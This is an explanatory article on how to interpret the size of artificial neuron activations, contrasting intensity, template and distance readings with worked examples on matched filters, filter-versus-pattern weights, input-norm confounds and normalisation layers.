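# Neurons as template matchers or as distance measures: what the size of an activation means

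## What a neuron computes, and two ways to read its output

An artificial neuron is the basic unit of a neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models and image classifiers. It combines a list of input numbers into a single number and passes the result to other neurons. Training determines how each neuron combines its inputs. Engineers don't decide what each neuron is for, so researchers have to study the trained network to find out. They often start with the inputs that produce a neuron's largest outputs, assuming that a large output means something is strongly present, such as an edge, a dog's head or a line of German text.

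In *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance* (2024), the independent researcher Alan Oursland proposed that a neuron may instead measure a distance. On this view, a small output means the input is close to something the neuron has learned, and an output of zero means the best match. The disagreement is about how to read one formula, which requires only school algebra.

### One neuron by hand

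The input to a neuron is a vector, which for this purpose is just an ordered list of numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, …). In the first layer of an image classifier these are pixel brightnesses; in deeper layers they are the outputs of earlier neurons. The neuron has its own list of the same length, the weight vector w, and one further number, the bias b. It multiplies each input number by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and adds the bias:

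z = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The sum of products, w·x, is the dot product of the two vectors, and z is the pre-activation. A simple function then turns z into the neuron's output, called its activation. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The absolute value, |z|, drops the minus sign instead, so −10 becomes 10.

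A neuron with two inputs might have weights w = (3, 4) and bias b = −10. For the input (4, 3), the pre-activation is z = 3·4 + 4·3 − 10 = 14, and ReLU and the absolute value both output 14. For the input (0, 0), z = −10, so ReLU outputs 0 and the absolute value outputs 10.

| Input x | Pre-activation z | ReLU output | Absolute-value output | Distance from the line z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 14 | 14 | 14 | 2.8 |
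| (1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−2, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | −10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

The last column uses some geometry. A vector with two entries can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to a point in the plane, and Pythagoras' theorem gives its length, or norm: ||w|| = √(3² + 4²) = 5. The input (4, 3) also has norm 5. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (4, 3) and w it is 24 / (5 · 5) = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The Euclidean distance between two vectors is the length of their difference, so (4, 3) is √2, or about 1.41, from w = (3, 4).

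These measures can disagree when the input's length changes. Doubling the input to (8, 6) leaves its cosine with w at 0.96, doubles the dot product from 24 to 48, and increases its Euclidean distance to w from 1.41 to about 5.39. By the dot product, the only one of the three that a neuron computes, the longer input is twice as similar to w as before, while by cosine it is equally similar and by distance it is much less similar.

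The inputs for which z is zero make up the neuron's zero surface. Here they satisfy 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10, which is a straight line through (2, 1) and (−2, 4). With three inputs the zero surface is a plane, and with 784, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, it is a hyperplane, the flat equivalent in higher dimensions. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the zero surface. In the two-input example, the step along the line from (2, 1) to (−2, 4) is (−4, 3), and its dot product with w = (3, 4) is zero. Moving one unit in the direction of w raises z by 5, the length of w, so an input's distance from the line is |z| / ||w||. For the input (4, 3), this is 14 / 5 = 2.8.

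The points (2, 1) and (−2, 4) lie 5 units apart, but the neuron outputs zero for both. A single neuron's output depends only on where the input lies along one direction.

### Three readings of the same number

On the intensity reading, a larger activation means that a feature, some property of the input such as a curved stroke, is more strongly present. In *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics*, Oursland (2025) points out that much ordinary practice assumes this. Training labels for a classifier assign the highest output to the correct class, and researchers commonly visualise what a neuron has learned by searching for the image that maximises its activation. In *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, Oursland (2024) complains that "intensity feature" has no agreed definition. Some writers tie it to the maximum activation, others to activations within some range. He concedes that his experiments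 cannot refute a view that lacks an agreed definition.

The template reading is a more specific version of the intensity reading. On this reading, the weight vector is the pattern sought and the activation is the degree of match, much like the score a matched filter gives a noisy signal when comparing it with a known shape. The bias then acts as a threshold, so with b = −10, a ReLU neuron outputs zero unless the dot product exceeds 10.

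The distance reading treats the activation as a measure of how far the input lies from a prototype, a learned reference point or region. With an absolute value activation, the output |w·x + b| is the input's distance from the surface where w·x + b = 0, multiplied by the length of w. For suitable weights, it equals one component of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from a distribution's mean in standard deviations along the distribution's own axes. An output of zero means the input lies on the surface, and Oursland calls this the strongest signal.

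A ReLU neuron also outputs zero for every input on the negative side of its zero surface. Oursland's February 2025 paper places the prototypes on the zero surface, but *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) treats the entire half of the input space where a ReLU neuron outputs zero as its prototype. For the neuron above, this makes (0, 0) and (−1000, −1000) perfect matches along with (2, 1), so the prototype is much less specific than the word suggests. Oursland illustrates the difference with five clusters of data, a to e, arranged along the direction of the weights. An absolute-value neuron whose zero surface runs through the middle cluster, c, gives its smallest outputs only to c, while a ReLU neuron whose zero surface lies at the edge of c gives zero to a, b and c.

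| | Intensity reading | Template reading | Distance reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large positive output | The feature is strongly present | The input matches the weights well | The input lies far from the prototype |
| Small positive output | The feature is weakly present | The match barely clears the threshold | The input lies near the prototype |
| Zero pre-activation | The feature is absent | The match only just reaches the threshold | The input matches the prototype |
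| Negative pre-activation, ReLU | The feature is absent | The match falls short of the threshold | The input still matches, if the prototype is the whole zero region |
| Negative pre-activation, absolute value | A large output still counts as strong presence | Awkward: the output grows as the match worsens | The input lies off the prototype, on the other side |

### What "what does it mean" can ask

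The network computes the same numbers under either reading. Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, accepts that only the semantics differ. The dispute is partly about words, but "what does this activation mean?" combines three questions, and the choice of reading matters more for some of them than for others.

The geometry of a single neuron determines which inputs produce a given output, however we interpret that output. If z = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 is the neuron's value before the activation function, a ReLU output of 14 comes only from inputs on the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 24. An absolute-value output of 14 comes from inputs on either that line or the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = −4, since z may be 14 or −14.

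What an observer can infer about the input from a neuron's output depends on which inputs occur. Suppose the network only ever receives cats, with inputs near (4, 3), and dogs, with inputs near (2, 1). An output near 14 then means a cat and an output near 0 means a dog, so the observer can identify either animal equally well. One person may call the neuron a cat detector and another a measure of distance from dogs, and the outputs alone won't show which is right. Probing, a standard research method, doesn't distinguish between these readings either. A probe is a small model that learns to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe work by Wes Gurnee and coauthors, who restricted probes to one neuron at a time and found neurons in language models from which they could predict whether a text was Python code. Such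 a probe can work whether the neuron's output rises or falls on Python code.

To find out what later layers do with a neuron's output, a researcher has to intervene in the network or trace its weights. One later neuron might multiply the output by 2 and count it towards "cat", while another multiplies it by −2 and counts it against "dog". Oursland notes that later weights can negate the output in this way and so hide which kind of measure the neuron has learned.

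A common intervention is ablation, which means setting a neuron's output to zero and observing the effect. Feucht and Bau report two cases from Bau's doctoral research. Removing one "snow" unit from a network that classifies scenes cut its accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. Setting twenty "tree" units to zero in a network that generates pictures of churches removed more than half of the tree pixels. The second result fits the intensity reading, on which zero means no tree. It is harder to explain on the distance reading, because zero would then mean a perfect match, yet most of the tree pixels disappeared when all twenty units were set to it. An advocate of the distance reading can consistently say that the units measure distance from scenes without trees, but this gives up the simple idea that a tree unit has trees as its prototype.

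### An older history than the reading itself

The intensity reading is usually said to be as old as the artificial neuron. Oursland traces it to the 1943 neuron model of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts and to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early learning machine, but the original papers only partly support this. The neuron in McCulloch and Pitts (1943), *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, either fires or does not, so its output has no size to interpret. It needs a fixed number of active excitatory synapses to fire, and a single active inhibitory synapse blocks it. McCulloch and Pitts did contribute the idea that a neuron's firing amounts to the proposition that its "adequate stimulus" has occurred. The units in Rosenblatt (1958), *The Perceptron*, also fire all or nothing, when the sum of their excitatory and inhibitory impulses reaches a threshold. Rosenblatt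 mentioned a graded version but set it aside. He also rejected the theory that recognition works by comparing an input with stored patterns, so he is an unlikely source for the template reading. His units do have a graded "value", but it measures how potent a unit's output impulses are, not how well an input matches. Graded strength is clearer in Selfridge (1959), whose Pandemonium recognises patterns with units called demons. Each cognitive demon computes a "shriek" from the evidence, and a decision demon picks the loudest. In 1972 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow stated the modern view almost word for word, writing that a high impulse frequency corresponds to high certainty that the neuron's trigger feature is present. Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces the passage.

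### Labelling a neuron by its strongest inputs

People who label neurons treat Barlow's principle almost as a working rule. Feucht and Bau describe two ways of applying it. One, which Dumitru Erhan proposed in 2009, is to start from an arbitrary image and adjust it step by step to maximize the neuron's output, keeping the image's norm fixed. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, this produced lines and curves for neurons in early layers and whole digits for neurons in late layers. The other way is to collect the real images that activate a neuron most, called its top-activating examples. Bau's research took the regions where a unit's activation was in its top 1% and checked which human concept, such as "plane" or "fur", covered the same regions.

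Researchers also label the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a few active features, with a penalty that keeps most of its activations at zero. Researchers use it to find interpretable directions in those vectors.

If the distance reading is right about a given neuron, its top-activating examples are the inputs farthest from what it has learned. In the toy case above, they would all be cats. The label "cat" would accurately predict the neuron's high outputs but leave out that its zero surface runs through the dogs. Looking at the inputs with the smallest outputs would reveal this. For an absolute-value neuron, a labeller can find them by sorting the inputs by |z|. For a ReLU neuron, every input with a negative pre-activation has an output of zero, so the labeller has to use z to rank them.

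Oursland raised a related difficulty in his first paper on the subject. Designers often want most values in an output layer to be zero, and he found it illogical that most outputs would then carry the strongest signal at once. The difficulty looks worse for a sparse autoencoder, where nearly every feature is zero on nearly every input.

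## The weight vector as a template

Labelling a neuron by the inputs that activate it most strongly makes most sense if its weight vector is a picture of what it detects. For detecting a known signal in white noise, the best weights are a copy of the signal. Several researchers worked this out independently in the 1940s, and engineers still use the result, called the matched filter, in radar and sonar.

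### The matched filter

Suppose an engineer knows the exact shape of a radar echo, written as a vector a, and wants to find out whether a noisy recording x contains it. The noise is white, meaning that each entry of x has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The engineer will compute a weighted sum, w·x, and has to choose the weights w.

If the recording contains the echo, the sum is w·a plus the weighted noise. The echo contributes a fixed amount, w·a. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation σ||w||, because independent errors combine by Pythagoras' rule. A good detector makes the echo's contribution large compared with the noise:

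w·a / (σ||w||) = (||a|| / σ) · cos θ

Here θ is the angle between w and a. The length of w cancels out because a longer w amplifies echo and noise equally, so the engineer can change the ratio only through the angle. The ratio is highest when θ is zero, so the best weights point in the same direction as the signal.

Suppose the signal is a = (3, 4) and the noise in each entry has standard deviation σ = 1. With weights (3, 4), the signal contributes 25 to the output and the noise has standard deviation 5, a ratio of 5. Using only the stronger entry, with weights (0, 1), gives a ratio of 4. Equal weights, (1, 1), give about 4.95, so in this example a rough copy of the signal does almost as well as an exact one.

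No linear filter achieves a higher signal-to-noise ratio in white Gaussian noise than a matched filter, according to IEEE's reference page *Matched filters*. The detector in LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Matched Filter Detector* compares many signals with one target and accepts the best match only if its score reaches a threshold. A ReLU neuron whose weights copy the signal does much the same, with its bias setting the threshold. The best argument for the template reading is that if training pushes a neuron towards good detection and the noise is white, its weights should come to resemble the signal.

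### Blurred digits in a linear classifier

A simple image classifier can have a single layer that computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each class and chooses the class with the largest sum. For 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, it has ten weight vectors of 784 numbers each. Each weight belongs to one pixel, so a researcher can display a weight vector as an image. The image often looks like a blurred digit. For the class "0", it is roughly a bright ring with a dark centre.

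The first step of training shows why. If all the weights start at zero, the classifier gives each digit a probability of 1/10. Gradient descent, the usual training method, then adds 0.9 times every image of a 3 to the weights for "3" and subtracts 0.1 times every other image. If there are equal numbers of each digit, the total change is proportional to the average image of a 3 minus the average of all the images.

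The blur comes from averaging over many people's handwriting. If a fifth of the writers put a bar through their sevens, the average 7 has a bar fainter than any of them drew. Later training steps also add and subtract images, but the images that the classifier gets wrong count for more, so the weights drift away from the class averages.

### Deep networks as collections of templates

*Mad Max* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) extended the template reading to deep networks. Its theory covers networks built from piecewise linear parts, each of which outputs the largest of a few linear functions. ReLU outputs the larger of 0 and z, the absolute value outputs the larger of z and −z, and max-pooling outputs the largest of several neighbouring values. For any given input, the whole network therefore reduces to one weighted sum plus a bias, although the weights and bias can change with the input.

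A small network shows how this works. Its first neuron is the one from the previous section, with pre-activation 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10. Its second has pre-activation x₁ − x₂. Both use ReLU, and the network's output is twice the first activation minus the second. For the input (4, 3), both neurons are active, and the output is

2(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10) − (x₁ − x₂) = 5x₁ + 9x₂ − 20 = 27.

For (1, 2), the second neuron outputs zero, which leaves 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 20 = 2. The network's template is (5, 9) for the first input and (6, 8) for the second input.

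In a classifier, the template for a class is the gradient of its score, which measures how much the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. Researchers were already displaying these gradients as "saliency maps" when Balestriero and Baraniuk proved that the maps describe the local function exactly in piecewise linear networks. In other networks, the maps are approximations.

The word "matching" also has a precise basis. A spline is a function assembled from simple pieces, and it is convex if its graph never curves downwards. *Deep Neural Networks* (2017), an earlier paper on splines, proves that the piece of a convex spline that applies to an input is the one that gives the highest output for it. A deep network is usually not convex, because later layers have negative weights. Balestriero and Baraniuk therefore describe its matching as greedy, meaning that each layer selects its own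 highest-scoring pieces and the overall combination may not be the best one available.

They displayed templates for networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They found some resemblance to an "8" or an airplane, and to an "anti-8" or "anti-airplane", but conceded that the templates could look rather incoherent. In a more informative test, they compared the full network's accuracy with its accuracy when it used only the dot products between the image and the templates, without the accumulated bias. They ran this test both with and without batch normalisation, a common step that recentres and rescales values inside the network.

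| Training on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, templates and bias | Test accuracy, templates only |
|---|---|---|
| No biases, no batch normalisation | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Biases, no batch normalisation | 78.5% | 66.5% |
| Batch normalisation, no biases | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Biases and batch normalisation | 80.6% | 34.6% |

A network can evidently classify photographs quite well by templates alone if it has no biases. But the best network in the table loses more than half its accuracy when its bias is removed. Even on handwritten digits, which are much easier, the same kind of network falls from 99.5% to 81.9%. In such networks, a large dot product with the template is a poor guide to the decision, because the bias also varies with the input and can outweigh the dot product.

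Balestriero and Baraniuk also worked out what the templates would be in an idealised network flexible enough to give every training image its own templates. If all images are scaled to length 1 and the total size of the templates is limited, the best template for the correct class is a scaled copy of the image. The templates for the wrong classes are negative copies, each one ninth as long as the correct template when there are ten classes. In real networks trained on digits, the correct and incorrect templates pointed in more nearly opposite directions when the network was larger. However, a template that copies its own input is closer to memorisation than to a general picture of an 8.

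The theory is still in use, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reviews it as mathematical groundwork. But it applies to every network of this type, including one with random weights, so it isn't evidence that training has stored recognisable patterns. A layer of 100 ReLU neurons can divide its inputs into as many as 2¹⁰⁰ regions, each with its own linear function. The theory is also consistent with the distance reading. In the theory, an absolute-value neuron selects the better match of two opposite templates, w and −w, and its output is the same |w·x + b| that Oursland treats as a distance.

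### Searching for the strongest input

Activation maximisation, Erhan's search for a neuron's strongest input, only works with a limit on the input's size. Without one, the search never ends for a single linear unit, because the direction of steepest increase is always w, and adding w to the input always raises the pre-activation by ||w||². For the neuron with weights (3, 4), each addition of (3, 4) raises the pre-activation by 25, however large the input already is.

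Fixing the input norm, as Erhan did, stops the pre-activation from growing without bound. The input of norm ρ with the highest pre-activation is then ρw / ||w||. With w = (3, 4) and b = −10, that input is (3, 4) at norm 5, with a pre-activation of 15, and (30, 40) at norm 50, with a pre-activation of 240. For a linear unit, activation maximisation therefore only returns the weight vector, rescaled to the chosen norm.

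The best image also depends on the kind of constraint. If each pixel must instead lie between 0 and 1, the best image has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative. A pixel with a weight of 0.001 is then as white as one with a weight of 3, so the image is a black and white silhouette, without the shades of grey that the previous constraint produced.

In deep networks, researchers need further constraints to get a readable picture. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, searched for images that would reproduce a chosen pattern of activations across a layer. When they adjusted pixels directly, the images resembled noise. They got more readable images by building each one from waves of different frequencies and applying small random transformations at every step, so some of what makes such pictures look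 meaningful comes from the search procedure. They also warn that a single neuron's preferred input can mislead, partly because some neurons respond strongly to very different things.

Top-activating examples avoid artificial images because only images in the dataset can rank first. Researchers often use these examples together with optimised images. Feucht and Bau describe how Gabriel Goh and colleagues used both on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and identified a "Spider-Man" neuron in its final layer. Agreement between an optimised image and real examples is better evidence for a label than either alone, but the two can disagree even for a linear unit when its inputs share noise.

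### Weights that cancel noise

The matched filter copies the signal because white noise gives it nothing to cancel. Suppose instead that two sensors pick up the same disturbance. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the example of a heartbeat in a brain recording. The first sensor picks up brain activity plus heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. With s for the amount of brain activity and n for the heartbeat,

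x = s(1, 0) + n(1, 1), so x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n.

The weights (1, −1) compute x₁ − x₂, which equals s. If s = 2 and n = 5, the input is (7, 5) and the output is 2. If s = 2 and n = −3, the input is (−1, −3) and the output is still 2. Weights that copied the signal, (1, 0), would output 7 and −1 for these two inputs.

The best weights are at 45 degrees to the signal, and they give the second sensor as much weight as the first, even though the second carries no brain activity. Haufe and colleagues point out that this is dangerous if a surgeon decides where to cut by looking for large weights.

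The output of this unit still equals the amount of signal present, so the intensity reading holds. But the further claim that the weights are a picture of the signal is false here.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, vary the noise and the signal in the same two-number example. If the noise changes direction from (1, 1) to (1, −1), the weights have to change from (1, −1) to (1, 1), because they must stay perpendicular to the noise to cancel it. If the signal changes direction instead, the weights need at most a new length or sign. In this example, the noise alone determines the direction of the weight vector, apart from its sign.

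The general rule replaces σ² with the noise covariance matrix Σ, a table that records how much the noise in each input varies and how strongly it varies together with the noise in every other input. Multiplying the inputs by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse of the matrix's square root, turns correlated noise into white noise. It also turns the signal a into Σ^(−1/2)a, and the matched filter for the transformed inputs is a copy of that. Expressing the same calculation in terms of the original inputs multiplies by Σ^(−1/2) a second time, which gives

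w ∝ Σ⁻¹a

where ∝ means "proportional to". White noise has the same variance everywhere and no correlations, so Σ⁻¹ only rescales a and the weights copy the signal again.

In the heartbeat example, all the noise lies along one line, so Σ has no inverse. Adding independent noise to each sensor makes Σ invertible and shows how the two cases connect. If the shared noise has variance 1 and each sensor's independent noise has variance v, the best weights are proportional to (1 + v, −1).

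| Variance of independent noise, v | Best weights, scaled so the first is 1 | Angle from the signal (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | (1, −1) | 45° |
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 27° |
| 9 | (1, −0.1) | 6° |
| 99 | (1, −0.01) | 0.6° |

The error in reading the weights as a template therefore depends on how much of the noise the inputs share. Haufe and colleagues constructed a worse case, in which the averages of two classes differ only in the first input. The first input alone correlates with the class at 0.83, and the second at 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the uninformative second input twice the weight of the first, and its output correlates with the class at 0.92.

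### Recovering the pattern from the data

Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and the signal's direction in the data a pattern. A filter describes how to extract a quantity from the inputs, and a pattern describes how that quantity shows up in them. For a single output y, their formula for the pattern is

pattern = Σₓw / var(y) = cov(x, y) / var(y)

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs themselves, signal included. In practice, a researcher runs the unit on data and measures how each input varies with the output. In the heartbeat example the output is s. If s and n are independent and s has variance 1, the covariance of s with x₁ is 1 and with x₂ is 0, so the formula returns (1, 0), the true signal. Filter and pattern point the same way if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, which real brain recordings almost never are.

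This also explains how activation maximisation and top-activating examples can disagree. With the input norm fixed, activation maximisation returns the filter direction, (1, −1). The top-activating examples are the inputs with the largest s, whatever their n. Their average points along the pattern, (1, 0), because positive and negative values of n cancel out. Individual examples may resemble neither the filter nor the pattern, as (7, 5) and (−1, −3) did, so a researcher who inspects only a handful may mostly see the heartbeat.

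The conversion returns the pattern of whatever the unit extracts, even if that is a mixture of brain activity and heartbeat. The signs of the pattern's entries also need care, because arbitrary choices such as the class labels can flip them. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, which applies the conversion to magnetic brain recordings, uses only the size of each entry for this reason. Some data produce smaller errors than the constructed examples do. In partly simulated recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, inputs without signal seldom received high weights.

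### Filters and patterns in a trained network

Kindermans and colleagues tested neurons throughout VGG-16, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, to find out which case applies to deep networks. For each neuron, they used a candidate direction to estimate the signal part of the input, then subtracted that part. They measured how well a linear model could predict the neuron's output from what remained, with poorer predictions indicating a better candidate.

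In the first layer, the weight vectors removed some of the information, which suggests that filters and patterns are similar there. In higher layers, the weight vectors did little better than random directions. Directions computed from the data, using essentially the covariance formula above, did much better in every layer. Part of that advantage is expected, because Kindermans and colleagues derived those directions from the same criterion they used for scoring, although they scored them on new images. The comparison between weights and random directions is more informative, because neither was fitted to the criterion. It suggests that inputs to the higher layers are so strongly correlated that little can be inferred from a neuron's weight vector about its typical input.

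In a second test, Kindermans and colleagues used each method to rank small patches of an image by importance, then blanked them out in that order and measured the drop in the classifier's confidence. Patterns from the simple covariance formula did worse than the weights. The version that clearly did best computes one pattern from inputs with a positive pre-activation and another from the rest. ReLU discards negative values, so a neuron's weights only have to cancel the noise in inputs that activate it, and that noise may differ from the noise elsewhere. Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt later applied this version to text classifiers in *Learning Explanations from Language Data* (2018). They reported meaningful explanations but saw room for improvement.

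The weights still describe exactly what a unit responds to. In the heartbeat example, raising x₂ by 1 while holding x₁ fixed lowers the output by 1 on any data. But what the unit detects also depends on the data. With the shared heartbeat, (1, −1) detects brain activity in the first sensor. If the brain activity reached only the second sensor, the same weights would detect that activity with its sign reversed. A researcher with only the weights can't tell which of the two the unit detects.

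## How input length distorts the dot product

Even if a neuron's weights are an exact copy of the pattern it detects, its largest outputs may come from inputs that match the pattern badly. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2017), in *Cosine Normalization*, start from the standard factorisation of the dot product:

w·x = ||w|| ||x|| cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the weights and the input, and only its cosine measures how well their directions match. For a single neuron, ||w|| is constant, but ||x|| varies from input to input, so a long input can produce a larger dot product than a better aligned but shorter one, a problem called the norm confound.

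The weight vector w = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, which makes the effect easy to see.

| Input x | Input norm | Cosine with w | Dot product | ReLU output with bias −2 | Euclidean distance from w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 4.47 |

The first input is identical to the weight vector. The second is 53 degrees away from it, but its dot product is three times as large. With a bias of −2, only the second input activates the neuron. Any input at that angle has a larger dot product than the first input if it is longer than 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

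Whether this is an error depends on what the score should measure. The input (5, 0) is the sum of 3w and a remainder, (3.2, −2.4), which is perpendicular to w and has length 4. The input therefore contains three times as much of the pattern as the first input, and the intensity reading holds if "strongly present" means "present in a large amount". The template reading fails because a degree of match should decrease when most of the input is something else, but the remainder has no effect on the dot product.

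Input length carries useful information in radar, where a stronger echo should give a larger output. It is mostly not useful for classifying handwritten digits, since, as Luo and colleagues point out, multiplying the whole image of a digit by a constant adds nothing that helps to recognise it.

The input's norm also affects what a neuron learns. The gradient of w·x with respect to the weights is x, so for the same error signal, (5, 0) moves the weights five times as far as (0.6, 0.8).

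### Comparing inputs and comparing neurons

Ranking inputs by one neuron's output means ranking them by ||x|| cos θ, because the neuron's weights and bias are the same for every input. A long input can therefore outrank a shorter one that is better aligned with the weights.

A researcher who ranks several neurons by their outputs for one input has a different problem. The input norm is now the same for every neuron, and dividing neuron j's pre-activation by it gives

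zⱼ / ||x|| = ||wⱼ|| cos θⱼ + bⱼ / ||x||

Without biases, the input norm multiplies every neuron's score by the same number, so it can't change how the neurons rank, but differences in their weight norms can. For the input (1, 0), a neuron with weights (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.8 and scores 0.8. A neuron with weights (1.2, 1.6) has a cosine of 0.6 but scores 1.2, because its weight vector is twice as long.

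Biases can also change which neuron has the larger activation, and they matter less for longer inputs. If the second neuron instead has weights (0.6, 0.8) and a bias of 0.5, its activation is larger than the first neuron's on the input (1, 0), at 1.1 versus 0.8, but smaller on (5, 0), at 3.5 versus 4.

Multiplying all the scores by the same factor can also change how decisive a result looks. Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which depends on the differences between scores. Luo and colleagues give the example of scores 1 and 2, which become probabilities of 27% and 73%. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by ten changes the scores to 10 and 20. The same class still has the highest score, but its probability rises to almost 100%.

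The scale of a ReLU neuron's activation is arbitrary. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activation ten times as large but leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. Calling one neuron "more active" than another therefore means little without considering their outgoing weights.

| Practice | What it compares | What can distort the ranking |
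|---|---|---|
| Collecting top-activating examples | Inputs, for one neuron | Input norm |
| Activation maximisation at a fixed norm | Inputs, for one neuron | Input norm has no effect on a linear unit |
| Marking the regions in a unit's top 1% of activations | Image patches, for one unit | Norm of each patch |
| Listing the most active neurons on one input | Neurons, for one input | Weight norms and biases |
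| Choosing the class with the highest score | Output neurons, for one input | Weight norms and biases |

Bau's research used the third practice to match units with concepts. This practice compares inputs even within a single photograph, because a convolutional network applies the same weights to many small patches. Luo and colleagues note that neurons in a fully connected layer share one input norm, whereas each patch has its own. A high-contrast patch could therefore reach the top 1% with a mediocre match.

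Some studies rank inputs by one measure and test the resulting labels by another. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) broke down a language model's activations into features, each a weighted group of neurons. They had GPT-4o-mini describe each feature from the texts with the highest coefficients for it. Doubling an activation vector doubles its coefficients, so this step favours long vectors. They then generated five sentences that fitted each description and five neutral ones, and scored every sentence by its highest cosine similarity with the feature. They chose cosine to put different methods on the same scale, but it also means that a label drawn from unusually long vectors is tested with a measure that length does not affect.

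The dot product can mislead a memory model, which receives a damaged copy of a stored pattern and should return the original. Suppose the model has stored (0.6, 0.8) and (5, 0) and receives a perfect copy of the first. The dot products are 1 and 3, so a model that picks the highest returns the wrong pattern. *Universal Hopfield Networks* (Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of scoring stored patterns. On many tasks, models retrieved patterns substantially better with Euclidean distance or Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences between entries) than with the dot product. If all stored patterns had the same length, Euclidean distance and the dot product would rank them identically.

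### What LayerNorm and RMSNorm remove

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, already remove much of the length inside the network. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, report that most modern ones apply RMSNorm to the vector entering each attention or feed-forward block:

RMSNorm(x) = √d · (x / ||x||) ⊙ g

Here d is the number of entries in x, g is a learned list of gains, one per entry, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If both gains are 1, RMSNorm turns (5, 0) into (1.41, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) into (0.85, 1.13). A neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8) then gives them scores of 0.85 and 1.41, so the better match gets the higher score. The input (50, 0) also scores 0.85.

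The gains are the same for every input, so they do not restore the length, but they do change which direction scores highest. A neuron with weights w behind gains g computes the same thing as a neuron with weights g ⊙ w and no gains. With g = (3, 1), the weights (0.6, 0.8) act like (1.8, 0.8), and the input (5, 0) scores 2.55 against 2.43 for the input (0.6, 0.8). The input (5, 0) is ahead again, but only because of its direction, since (50, 0) would also score 2.55. A neuron's weights therefore have to be multiplied by the gains before they can be read as a template.

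LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries:

LayerNorm(x) = ((x − μ) / σ) ⊙ g + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, and β is a learned shift. With gains of 1 and no shift, (3, 1, 2) becomes (1.22, −1.22, 0). The vectors (30, 10, 20), which is ten times as long, and (13, 11, 12), which has 10 added to every entry, give the same result. RMSNorm would turn (13, 11, 12) into about (1.08, 0.91, 1.00), keeping the large offset that the entries share. The shift β adds w·β to a neuron's pre-activation whatever the input, so it acts as an additional bias.

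The length of the input still affects a probe attached before normalisation. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and normalisation applies only to the copy that enters a block. Researchers often attach probes and sparse autoencoders to the unnormalised residual stream. Suppose this vector is (0.6, 0.8) for one token (a word or piece of a word) and (6, 8) for another. After RMSNorm, the next block receives the same vector for both, but a linear probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) on the residual stream outputs 1 for the first token and 10 for the second. This mismatch led Naihin and Stambler to train sparse autoencoders that score features mainly by cosine similarity.

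### Building the correction into the neuron

Weight normalisation, an earlier method than RMSNorm, splits a neuron's weights into a direction v and a learned length g:

w = g · v / ||v||, so w·x = g ||x|| cos θ

Weight normalisation makes training easier to control, but the activation still depends on the input norm. Our example neuron has weights of length 1 and still responds more strongly to (5, 0). With weight normalisation, a researcher could compare neurons on one input by cosine alone only if they had equal g and no biases, but training generally gives each neuron its own g.

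Luo and colleagues proposed dividing by both lengths, which they called cosine normalisation:

cos θ = w·x / (||w|| ||x||)

The two inputs now score 1 and 0.6. In 2017, Luo and colleagues tested this method on digits, newsgroup posts, small photographs and house numbers, and reported lower error rates than with batch, weight or layer normalisation. They wanted to keep the pre-activation within a narrow range, and didn't test whether the neurons were easier to interpret.

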